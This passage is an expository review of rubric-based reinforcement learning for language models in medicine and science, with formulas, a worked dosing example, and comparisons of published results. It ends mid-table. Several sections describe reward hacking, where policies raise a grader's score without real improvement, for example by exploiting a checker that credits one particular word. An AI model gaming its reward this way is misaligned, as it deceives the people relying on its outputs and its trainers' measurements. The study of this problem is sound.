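# Whether rubric-based reinforcement learning carries verifiable-reward gains into non-verifiable domains

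## Verifiable rewards, rubric rewards and what carrying over would mean

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns that output a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. With a large language model, the output is usually a whole response to a prompt, and researchers call the model being trained the policy. Since 2024 the method has improved language models most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Rubric-based reinforcement learning is an attempt to get similar gains in medical advice, fiction, research reports and other work that no program can check. It replaces the program with a second language model that grades each response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted written criteria.

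Several groups have reported that the gains carry over, but "carry over" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. It helps to first understand how both kinds of reward work.

### Training against a check

Developers pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example responses. In the recipe that became standard around 2022, they then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this last stage, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

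*Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler arrangement, in which a function replaces the reward model and returns a fixed positive number for a correct response and 0 for any other. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For an instruction with a checkable constraint, it tests whether the text meets that constraint. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes by checking the output against a known answer or a test suite. The first gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3 to 87.6, and a 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse.

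*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took the same idea much further. The team trained a pretrained model only on rule-based rewards, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The model had to put its mathematical answers in a box so that a program could read them, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. A second reward covered the response's format. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 attempts per question. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark, it rose from about 55% to about 90%. The responses also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although the reward covered only the answer and its format. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, went through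 several more stages and beat 96.3% of human participants on the programming-contest site Codeforces.

By the end of that year, the AI researcher Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, described training with verifiable rewards as the major new stage that laboratories had added. He had already argued, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, that a task suits this training if a model can practise it, which means the model can start a fresh attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and have an automated process reward each one.

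### Where no check exists

Advice and fiction meet the first two of Karpathy's conditions but lack an automated reward. A model can easily write a thousand short stories for the same prompt, but scoring them is harder to automate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Someone has to judge the response's clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, and there is no definitive answer to compare it with. In earlier remarks that Willison also collected, Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke.

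A non-verifiable domain is a kind of task where no program can decide whether an output is right or good. Some of these tasks still have parts that can be checked. A medical question may have a correct diagnosis, and a research report contains claims that a reader can look up. But a program that confirmed the diagnosis could not determine whether the advice was safe, complete and usable by the person who asked.

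The intermediate versions of DeepSeek-R1 give some evidence, mostly discouraging, on whether training on mathematics also improves performance in other domains. Between the versions before and after the main stage of reasoning training, AIME accuracy rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses to open-ended prompts, rose from 50.1 to 55.8, but the score on the similar Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Guo and colleagues concluded that reasoning-oriented reinforcement learning had only a limited influence on user-preference benchmarks. If this pattern is typical, it supports Wei's expectation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* of a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. Improving a model's advice through reinforcement learning probably requires rewarding the advice itself.

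The obvious candidate is a learned reward model, but its main hazard is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving, or while worsening, the quality the reward stands for. When Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. They had kept learned reward models out of the reasoning training because of this risk, and they used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. For writing and similar tasks, they relied on supervised data from human annotators and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They called scaling reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

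A developer can also skip the reward model and ask an existing language model for an overall score, say from 1 to 10, or for a preference between two responses. A language model used this way, without a rubric, is a plain LLM judge. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* reviews the known biases of such judges, which tend to favour longer responses, responses in certain positions in the prompt, and their own outputs. They also tend to do badly on questions they could not answer themselves. These biases distort evaluation results, but they are worse in training, because the policy gets thousands of attempts at finding whatever the judge overrates.

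### From one score to a list of criteria

Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria that a marker can apply independently and reproducibly. In the finest-grained rubrics, each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition, so the marker decides only whether the response meets it, without grading how well it does so.

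For example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, published a training set of medical questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of chemical amount), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid overcorrection is harmful. The rubric has seven criteria, including that the response must recommend about 150 mEq and must show the steps that lead to 780. No string-matching program could reliably check free text against these criteria, but a language model has a fair chance of doing so.

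In order, the training recipe goes like this:

1. Obtain a rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 criteria per question on average. Each criterion carries a label: essential, important, optional or pitfall. Rubrics can also come from human experts.
2. Sample a group of responses to the prompt from the current policy. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16.
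3. Have the grader mark every response. The grader is the language model that applies the rubric during training, and it normally judges each criterion as met or not met.
4. Combine the verdicts into one number, the rubric reward.
5. Update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), so that responses scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. Then move on to new prompts.

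*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats the rubric generator, the grader and the combining rule as separate components. This helps with diagnosing a run that goes wrong, because even a good grader can't make up for a rubric that omits the important point.

For the fourth step, the usual rule is a normalized weighted sum. If a rubric has $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, the rubric reward is

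$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A response that meets every criterion scores 1. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls, and phrased the pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation") so that avoiding one earns credit. They also tried a variant in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) also uses the weighted-sum formula, applying it to feedback on student essays. Some groups have changed the formula. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall violation cancels all credit from the other criteria.

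The fifth step comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

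A positive advantage raises the probability of the response's tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time), and a negative one lowers it. GRPO keeps the steps small by clipping the change in probability within an update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model. It needs only one number per response, and that number can come from any source. Shao and colleagues first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, DeepSeek-R1 used it with rules, and a rubric can also supply the reward.

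Gunjal and colleagues show that a verifiable reward is a rubric reward with one criterion. They set $k=1$ and $w_1=1$ and let $c_1$ be an exact match with the known answer. The algebra is correct, but it gives less reason than it seems to for expecting the gains to carry over. Verifiable rewards worked because a program computed $c_1$ and the policy had few ways to fool it, not because of the weighted sum. With a rubric, a language model judges each $c_j$. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which otherwise treats errors in rewards as tolerable, notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the verifier. In coding, where both kinds of reward are available, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which rubrics from a relatively weak model could not match rewards from tests.

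### A worked example

Suppose the rubric for the bicarbonate question is cut down to four criteria, one with each label, so that the weights total 2.9, and the policy produces four answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq and warns about overcorrection, but shows no working. Answer B shows the calculation, interprets the laboratory values and gives the warning, but recommends 400 mEq. Answer C meets all four criteria. Answer D gives the warning and little else.

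| Answer | Recommends about 150 mEq (essential, 1.0) | Shows the calculation (important, 0.7) | Interprets the base deficit (optional, 0.3) | Warns of overcorrection (pitfall avoided, 0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | yes | 1.9/2.9 = 0.655 | 0 |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | 1.9/2.9 = 0.655 | 0 |
| C | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.9/2.9 = 1.0 | +1.41 |
| D | no | no | no | yes | 0.9/2.9 = 0.310 | −1.41 |

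The mean reward is 0.655, so A and B both get an advantage of zero. The update pushes the policy toward C and away from D, but A and B contribute nothing to it, although a physician would care a great deal about the difference between them. If C is removed from the group, the mean drops to 0.540, B lands above it, and training reinforces an answer with the wrong dose. This happens because the weights let one important and one optional criterion together offset an essential one, and two important criteria outweigh it. The veto in *V-Rubrics* would not help here, since B avoids the pitfall.

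All four answers give the warning, so that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out of the advantages. Only criteria on which the responses differ affect the policy update. Dividing by 2.9 makes scores comparable between prompts, but it also cancels out within a group and has no effect on the update.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 responses tie and the last earns credit for one extra criterion. Its advantage is the square root of 15, about 3.87, whether the criterion was essential or optional and whether the grader was right or wrong. A single wrong verdict in an otherwise tied group therefore produces a large update in a random direction, or in a consistently bad direction if the grader always makes the same mistake.

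If all the responses get the same score, they provide no training signal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, trace one source of such ties to the prompts. Open-ended prompts lead to vague rubrics. When they narrowed the prompts naively, the rewriting introduced fabricated references that no model could verify, so every response failed and training received no signal.

### Four claims inside one phrase

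The least demanding claim is that the rubric score rises during training. GRPO directly optimizes that score, so a rise mostly confirms that the optimizer works. The score can also rise when the model is reward hacking, as happened with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward.

Readers usually take carrying over to mean something stronger, that quality rises by independent measures. Showing this requires scores from a person or model that played no part in the reward, or at least scores on held-out criteria, which the training reward did not include. Some evaluations are only partly independent. DeepSeek-R1's Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in its final stage of training, but its helpfulness reward model was trained on preferences that DeepSeek collected with Arena-Hard's prompt format. The benchmark used a different model as its judge, which makes the result somewhat more independent. Chatbot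 Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, provides better evidence. The finished DeepSeek-R1 tied for first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style. However, users were voting on the whole model, so their votes cannot isolate the preference reward's contribution.

Another claim is that rubric rewards keep improving a model with more training, as verifiable rewards do. This continued improvement is much of what made the results in mathematics so striking. Karpathy credits most of the progress of 2025 to the much longer optimization that verifiable rewards allow. DeepSeek's reasoning run was still improving after 8,000 updates, when the team doubled the permitted response length and accuracy jumped again. DeepSeek used its preference reward for only 400 updates. Rubric rewards might stay useful for a length of training anywhere between these two. A method that helps for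 a few hundred steps and then stalls or turns harmful is still worth having, but it wouldn't reproduce the sustained improvement seen in mathematics.

The most ambitious claim is that the policy goes beyond what its grader could write or recognize. This is routine with verifiable rewards. A program that compares two numbers can correctly mark answers to competition problems it cannot solve, so the checker's ability does not limit the policy. With a rubric grader, a policy could well learn to write better answers than the grader can, because models are often better at picking good outputs than at producing them, a difference that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls the generation-verification gap. It is harder to see how training would select for merits that the grader cannot recognize even with a rubric, since two answers that differ only in such a merit receive the same reward.

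The sections that follow test these claims in turn, starting with the first experiments in medicine and science.

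## First results in medical advice and scientific questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave researchers a ready-made test for rubric rewards in medical advice. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for marking a model's replies. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication quality, awareness of context and instruction following. In one of the harder conversations, an obstetrics resident asks whether to raise insulin from 16 to 20 units for a patient with gestational diabetes whose fasting glucose is still near 105 mg/dl. In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) favour an answer that supports a cautious adjustment and warns about low blood sugar.

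OpenAI also defined two subsets. HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and no model scored above 32 out of 100 on it at release. Dou and colleagues found that leading models scored about the same on Consensus but differed more on Hard, which makes Hard the more sensitive measure of progress.

A HealthBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which model graded the answers. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several models grade the same answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1, the grader in OpenAI's own protocol, gave them 7.0, while a more lenient grader gave them 24.4. Many reported training gains are smaller than that difference, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

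### Rubrics as Rewards

Later work usually starts from an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, published at ICLR 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model, in separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics. Both models were given the reference answers and instructed to include 7 to 20 items in each rubric. The grader was gpt-4o-mini, and training lasted 300 updates.

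Besides the two rubric rewards already described (the weighted sum and the single rating from a grader that has read the rubric), they tried three others:

- a direct rating from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 against the reference answer
- a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", for every prompt

The single rating with the rubric in view did best overall, beating the direct rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This method lets the grader decide how to weigh the criteria instead of computing a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. The generic list did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which they attribute to the list missing what each question specifically required.

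Both percentages are relative. Scale AI, where the researchers worked, gave the scores for an earlier version of the experiment, in which the gain was slightly smaller. The scores were 24.9 with the direct rating and 31.9 with the rubric, a gain of 7 points, or 28% in relative terms.

In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and held out 1,000 others, which they call HealthBench-1k, for testing. This let them compare model-written rubrics with those written by physicians.

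| Training method | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9 |

Showing the grader a reference answer improves on the direct rating by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 8.1 points gained by showing it a rubric that a model wrote without a reference. The two benefits overlap, since using both adds 12.0 points, less than their sum of 15.9. Much of the advantage over the direct rating therefore comes from giving the grader something definite to compare the response with.

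Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric variant is significantly better than the reference-based rating, but the 0.3-point difference in their table is too small to support that. They also report two scores, 35.9 and 37.2, for what appears to be the same setup, with rubrics from o3-mini with reference answers, the same pool of training prompts and the same starting model. If runs vary this much, the 1.1-point difference between physician-written and model-written rubrics is weak evidence too. It is safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. That is still useful, since physicians' time is expensive. It is also mildly reassuring about the benchmark, because the physicians' rubrics should have scored higher if the policy were only picking up the style of HealthBench's criteria.

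The design of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9, but removing only the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because doing so requires anticipating how a response will go wrong. A stronger rubric writer helped modestly. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2 and those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 31.9. Since even the small model's rubrics beat the direct rating by 8 points, much of the benefit probably doesn't depend on expert knowledge. A list of fairly obvious points may be enough to stop the grader from rewarding a general impression of quality.

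### A test with an answer key

Every HealthBench score depends on a language model's judgments, and in this experiment gpt-4o-mini was both grader and evaluator. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is smaller but harder to attribute to the policy exploiting its grader. A program extracts the option the policy chose and compares it with the key, and GPT-4o is used only when extraction fails. Sounding thorough, for example, might raise a policy's score from gpt-4o-mini but would not raise its score on this test. Gunjal and colleagues also shuffled the options and averaged ten runs.

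The gain is small, however. If the directly rated policy answered 35% of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain would be about 2.5 percentage points, or five questions. The researchers also chose the science prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subject categories, so the test was close to the training material. The result comes from the science policy, so it is little evidence about the policy trained on medical prompts, whose gain depends on gpt-4o-mini's grading.

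Multiple-choice results are also limited because choosing the right option is a verifiable task. A gain there is evidence that rubric training improved the policy's knowledge or reasoning in some way that doesn't depend on the grader, but not that its explanations became clearer or its advice safer. For a claim about non-verifiable domains, an answer key is most useful as a check against reward hacking, alongside an independent judgment of the free text.

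### Rubrics from scientific documents

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains on answer-key tests. The team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to turn scientific and technical documents into about 100,000 questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question. The grader, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and could give partial credit on each criterion.

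They give a statistical argument for using many criteria. Suppose the grader's errors on the criteria are independent, average out to zero and have variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the error in the whole reward is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where $M_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of criteria. For the four-criterion bicarbonate rubric used earlier as an example, it comes to 3.5, so the error variance is less than a third of that of a single verdict. Bhattarai and colleagues point out that errors the grader makes consistently do not average out.

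On test questions the policy had not trained on, its share of rubric credit rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while supervised training on answers from the same documents reached 41.8%. The 71.7% looks a little too high, because it puts an 8-billion-parameter model, answering technical questions without sources, close to GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote the rubrics. The same grader marked both training and test responses, so the policy may well have learned a good deal about what that grader gives credit for.

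The answer-key results show that it learned something else as well:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2 | 32.3 |

The starting model scored at chance on both versions of GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. This makes the gains of 8 to 9 points harder to interpret, because the policy may have become better at science or at working through a question to a definite choice, which it had previously failed to do. The figures come from a single training run and have no reported confidence intervals. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that the method would also suit legal drafting and clinical summarization, but they didn't train a model on either.

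### Getting more out of the verdicts

The studies above reduce the grader's verdicts to one number, which loses the detail in them. Two methods from autumn 2026 try to use that detail.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL) in October. RSRL groups criteria from many questions into shared capabilities. Science has six, including causal explanation, experimental design and the assessment of evidence. Before each update, the current policy writes four trial answers to a question, and the training program uses their scores and results from earlier questions to find the policy's weakest capability. If the policy scores badly on that capability and almost never succeeds at it, the policy writes half of the eight training answers with a hint that steers it toward that capability. The program then reweights those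 answers, because the policy would have been less likely to write them without the hint. Finally, the program gives extra credit to answers that score better on the weak capability than on the whole rubric, as long as this does not reverse the order of two answers when both scores rank them the same way.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 100 updates on 2,460 science questions from the RubricHub collection. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and a different model, Gemma-4-31B, to evaluate open-ended answers. ResearchQA and SQAv2 are sets of open-ended research questions.

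| Method | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | RubricHub | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5 | 81.4 | 50.8 | 42.8 |
| Supervised training | 69.4 | 83.2 | 50.6 | 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without rubrics | 64.3 | 83.1 | 52.4 | 43.8 |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 69.4 | 84.0 | 54.9 | 45.2 |
| RuscaRL | 69.3 | 81.2 | 53.1 | 41.9 |
| RSRL | 71.9 | 85.8 | 55.0 | 47.6 |

The separate evaluator makes this better evidence than most. The ordinary rubric reward improved all four scores, including a gain of 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. RSRL doubled that gain to 4.8 points, but on a set of 198 questions that is only nine or ten questions. RuscaRL, which guides the policy with parts of the rubric early in training and gradually withdraws them, gained nearly 5 points on ResearchQA but lost almost 1 on GPQA-Diamond. Higher rubric scores evidently don't guarantee higher accuracy on questions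 with known answers, and accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, has also fallen after rubric training.

It is less clear why RSRL works. On 128 development questions, it scored 55.4 overall, while the ordinary rubric reward scored 54.3. When Huang and colleagues removed either the hints or the extra credit, the score fell to about 48, well below the ordinary reward. Either the two parts help only together, or single runs vary so much that the 1.1-point lead could be luck.

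Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, leave the choice of responses alone and change the formula for the reward. Item response theory is the statistics behind many standardized tests. It treats a correct answer as evidence of ability, and the strength of the evidence depends on the question. In their method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), each response $i$ has an unknown quality $z_i$, and each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

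$$P_{ij}=\Phi\big(a_j(z_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the most probable value of $z_i$ given all the verdicts and a starting assumption that quality is normally distributed around zero.

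This can separate responses that tie under the weighted sum. In the bicarbonate example, answer A (right dose, no working) and answer B (wrong dose, working shown) both got 0.655. Suppose that the dose criterion is hard ($b=1$), the warning about overcorrection is easy ($b=-1$), the other two criteria lie in between ($b=0$), every discrimination is 1 and the assumed distribution of quality has variance 1. RRT then gives A about 0.06 and B about 0.55, so the answer with the wrong dose ranks higher. If the dose criterion's discrimination is 3 instead, A gets 0.82 and B stays at 0.55. The ranking then depends on how well the dose criterion tracks the other criteria across the policy's responses, and no longer on anyone's judgment that the dose matters most. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria in a rubric measure one shared quality, which is doubtful for medical answers because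 a response can be thorough and still dangerous.

The results are modest. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy and GPT-5.5 as the grader, the share of criteria met across four medical and scientific datasets rose from about 71% to 73.4% with the ordinary weighted sum, and to 75.1% with RRT. On two other starting models, RRT and the weighted sum came out within 0.2 points of each other. Each condition had a single training run, and the main results include no test with an answer key. The more dependable benefit may be that RRT needs fewer grader calls. By choosing the most informative criteria, it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum's average score with about half as many calls. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group, which means they contribute nothing to the update under the weighted sum.

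### Medical models trained on rubrics

The most elaborate medical system among these studies is Baichuan-M2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Baichuan. A language model proposed rubric criteria, and clinicians selected from them and assigned weights from −10 to 10. The team then trained a separate model to write such rubrics on demand. On 100 test cases, its rubrics matched the experts' 92.7% of the time, but Dou and colleagues counted two criteria as matching whenever they addressed the same aspect of a response. Reinforcement learning began with questions that have a definite answer, then used rubric rewards for open-ended questions, and ended with conversations with simulated patients with varied personalities and social backgrounds.

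Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard. At the time, only GPT-5 had scored higher, at 46.2. Dou and colleagues also asked medical experts to compare its answers with those of GPT-OSS-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred Baichuan-M2's communication in 67% of evaluations, its diagnosis in 43% and its handling of safety in 34%. Dou and colleagues report that it was ahead on all of these, but by much less on treatment and safety than on communication, and that part of its lead came from following Chinese guidelines more closely. Human judgments are rare in this literature, but these cannot isolate the effect of the rubrics, because the model had also gone through extra medical pretraining, 2 million supervised examples and training with verifiable rewards. Its mathematics scores, which are level with or slightly above those of Qwen3-32B, a general model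 of the same size, cannot isolate that effect either, but they do show that the whole training process left its mathematical ability intact.

Wang and colleagues isolate the effect much better. Their method, ORBIT, first trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 2,000 medical dialogues. For each dialogue, DeepSeek-R1 writes a rubric after seeing physician-written rubrics for similar HealthBench cases. The team kept every HealthBench Hard case out of this process. Qwen3-30B graded responses during training, and GPT-4.1 evaluated the trained model. The score on HealthBench Hard rose from 7.0 to 27.5 with 2,000 dialogues, 33.6 with 8,000, and 37.3 with 28,000. The last result puts a 4-billion-parameter model ahead of Baichuan-M2, which scored 34.5 with the same evaluator.

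The gain was very uneven, as the breakdown for the largest run makes clear:

| HealthBench Hard | Before | After 28,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.8 | 48.9 |
| Context awareness | 0 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Instruction following | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Communication quality | 57.5 | 42.1 |

Most of the improvement is in coverage. The policy learned to mention what a physician would want mentioned, but its answers became harder to read. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in communication to safety requirements in the rubrics. Dou and colleagues had a related problem with Baichuan-M2, whose answers tended to "cover everything" under rubric training. They gave a brevity bonus only to the better responses in a group, and only when the group as a whole scored well. On a sample of HealthBench, this shortened the answers while scores kept rising.

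In a smaller comparison, with GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator, rubrics based on retrieved HealthBench examples led to a score of 17.9, compared with 10.7 for rubrics written without them. Part of the difference is surely due to the retrieved examples making the rubrics more specific to each case. But the examples also came from the benchmark used to test the policy, so the policy had already trained on the same kind of criteria, though not on the same cases. The jump from 7.0 to 37.3 therefore probably overstates the improvement that a physician with no connection to HealthBench would notice.

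Wang and colleagues asked a physician to check the rubrics on 60 cases where the grading models had disagreed most. The physician considered 90.7% of the 686 criteria clinically meaningful, and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about whether a response met a criterion 79.6% of the time. By comparison, when Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repeat its verdicts, a verdict differed from the consensus only 1.3% of the time. The models and cases differ, but the results illustrate that a grader can be very consistent and still disagree with a doctor. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which presents Baichuan's next model, describes a partial remedy. It adds a second checker that compares individual medical claims with outside sources, because a single reward can favour fluent falsehoods over accuracy.

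### What the studies have in common

| Study | Policy | Source of the rubrics | Gain on rubric-scored tests | Result on tests with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o and o3-mini, from reference answers | up to 31% (relative) over a direct rating | 7% (relative) over a direct rating |
| Bhattarai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B, from documents | +45.6 points | +0.9 to +8.7 points |
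| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | the RubricHub dataset | +4.2 to +7.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Yazdani and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | existing datasets | +4.1 points | none in the main results |
| Dou and colleagues | Baichuan-M2, 32B | a rubric-writing model trained on clinicians' choices | 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, rubric effect not isolated | mathematics level with a similar model |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1, from HealthBench examples | +30.3 points | none in the main results |

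Most of the policies have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest models of 2026, and the grader is usually a larger or more capable model. Some of the apparent gain from rubrics may therefore be a small model catching up with a bigger one. One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this is not the full explanation. When Qwen3-4B graded its own training, its score on HealthBench Hard still rose from 7.2 to 13.6, although stronger graders raised it to 17 or 18. None of these experiments shows what rubric rewards would add to a frontier model.

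When studies tested the same policy with both answer keys and rubrics, the gains on answer-key tests were mostly smaller than the gains on rubrics, and all the direct evidence of answer-key gains is in science and mathematics. Medical advice is closer to what people mean by a non-verifiable domain, but the evidence there that rubric rewards themselves produce the improvement still comes almost entirely from language models applying physicians' criteria.

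## Comparing rubric rewards with a plain LLM judge and with supervised training

A skeptic could accept every score reported so far and still doubt that the rubrics caused the gains. With a rubric, the grader is still a language model giving opinions, only on smaller questions, so its mistakes still affect the reward. A stronger model has also usually written the rubric, often while looking at a reference answer, so the gains may come from indirect imitation and would then have little reason to continue past that model's level.

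People who work on training accept parts of this argument. In April 2026, Willison posted a comment under Karpathy's name that contrasts unit tests with writing, which is "much harder to explicitly judge". In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and point out that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives". They report that rubric graders err mostly by being too generous. On medical rubrics, one weak grader wrongly gave credit 10.3% of the time and wrongly withheld it 6.8% of the time, measured against a panel of frontier models. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%.

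Whether errors of this size matter depends on their pattern. Let $r^*$ be the correct verdict (1 or 0), $\tilde r$ the verdict the grader gives, $\rho^+$ the chance that it credits a failed criterion and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a met one. If the errors are otherwise random, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

The term $\rho^+$ is the same for every response, so subtracting GRPO's group average removes it, and the errors multiply the useful signal by $J$. For the weak grader, $J$ is about 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science. Random errors at those rates would slow learning somewhat without changing its direction. Experiments in mathematics mostly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems,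 compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. However, a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Errors that the policy can trigger at will are far worse. In an arithmetic task where the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing one particular word, training ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the same kind of flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. So besides citing a grader's error rate, a skeptic has to show that the policy can find and reproduce the errors and that the rubric does little to stop it.

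### Four controls

The notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* summarize one of Karpathy's arguments as "why reinforcement learning is terrible (but everything else is much worse)". Similarly, a flawed rubric reward is still worth using if the alternatives are worse. Four comparisons would largely settle whether they are worse.

| Control | What it takes away | What to conclude if rubric rewards do no better |
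|---|---|---|
| The same judge gives an overall score without a rubric | The criteria | The criteria add nothing to the judge's own opinion |
| The same judge sees a reference answer instead of a rubric | The criteria, but not the knowledge behind them | The gain comes from the reference answer |
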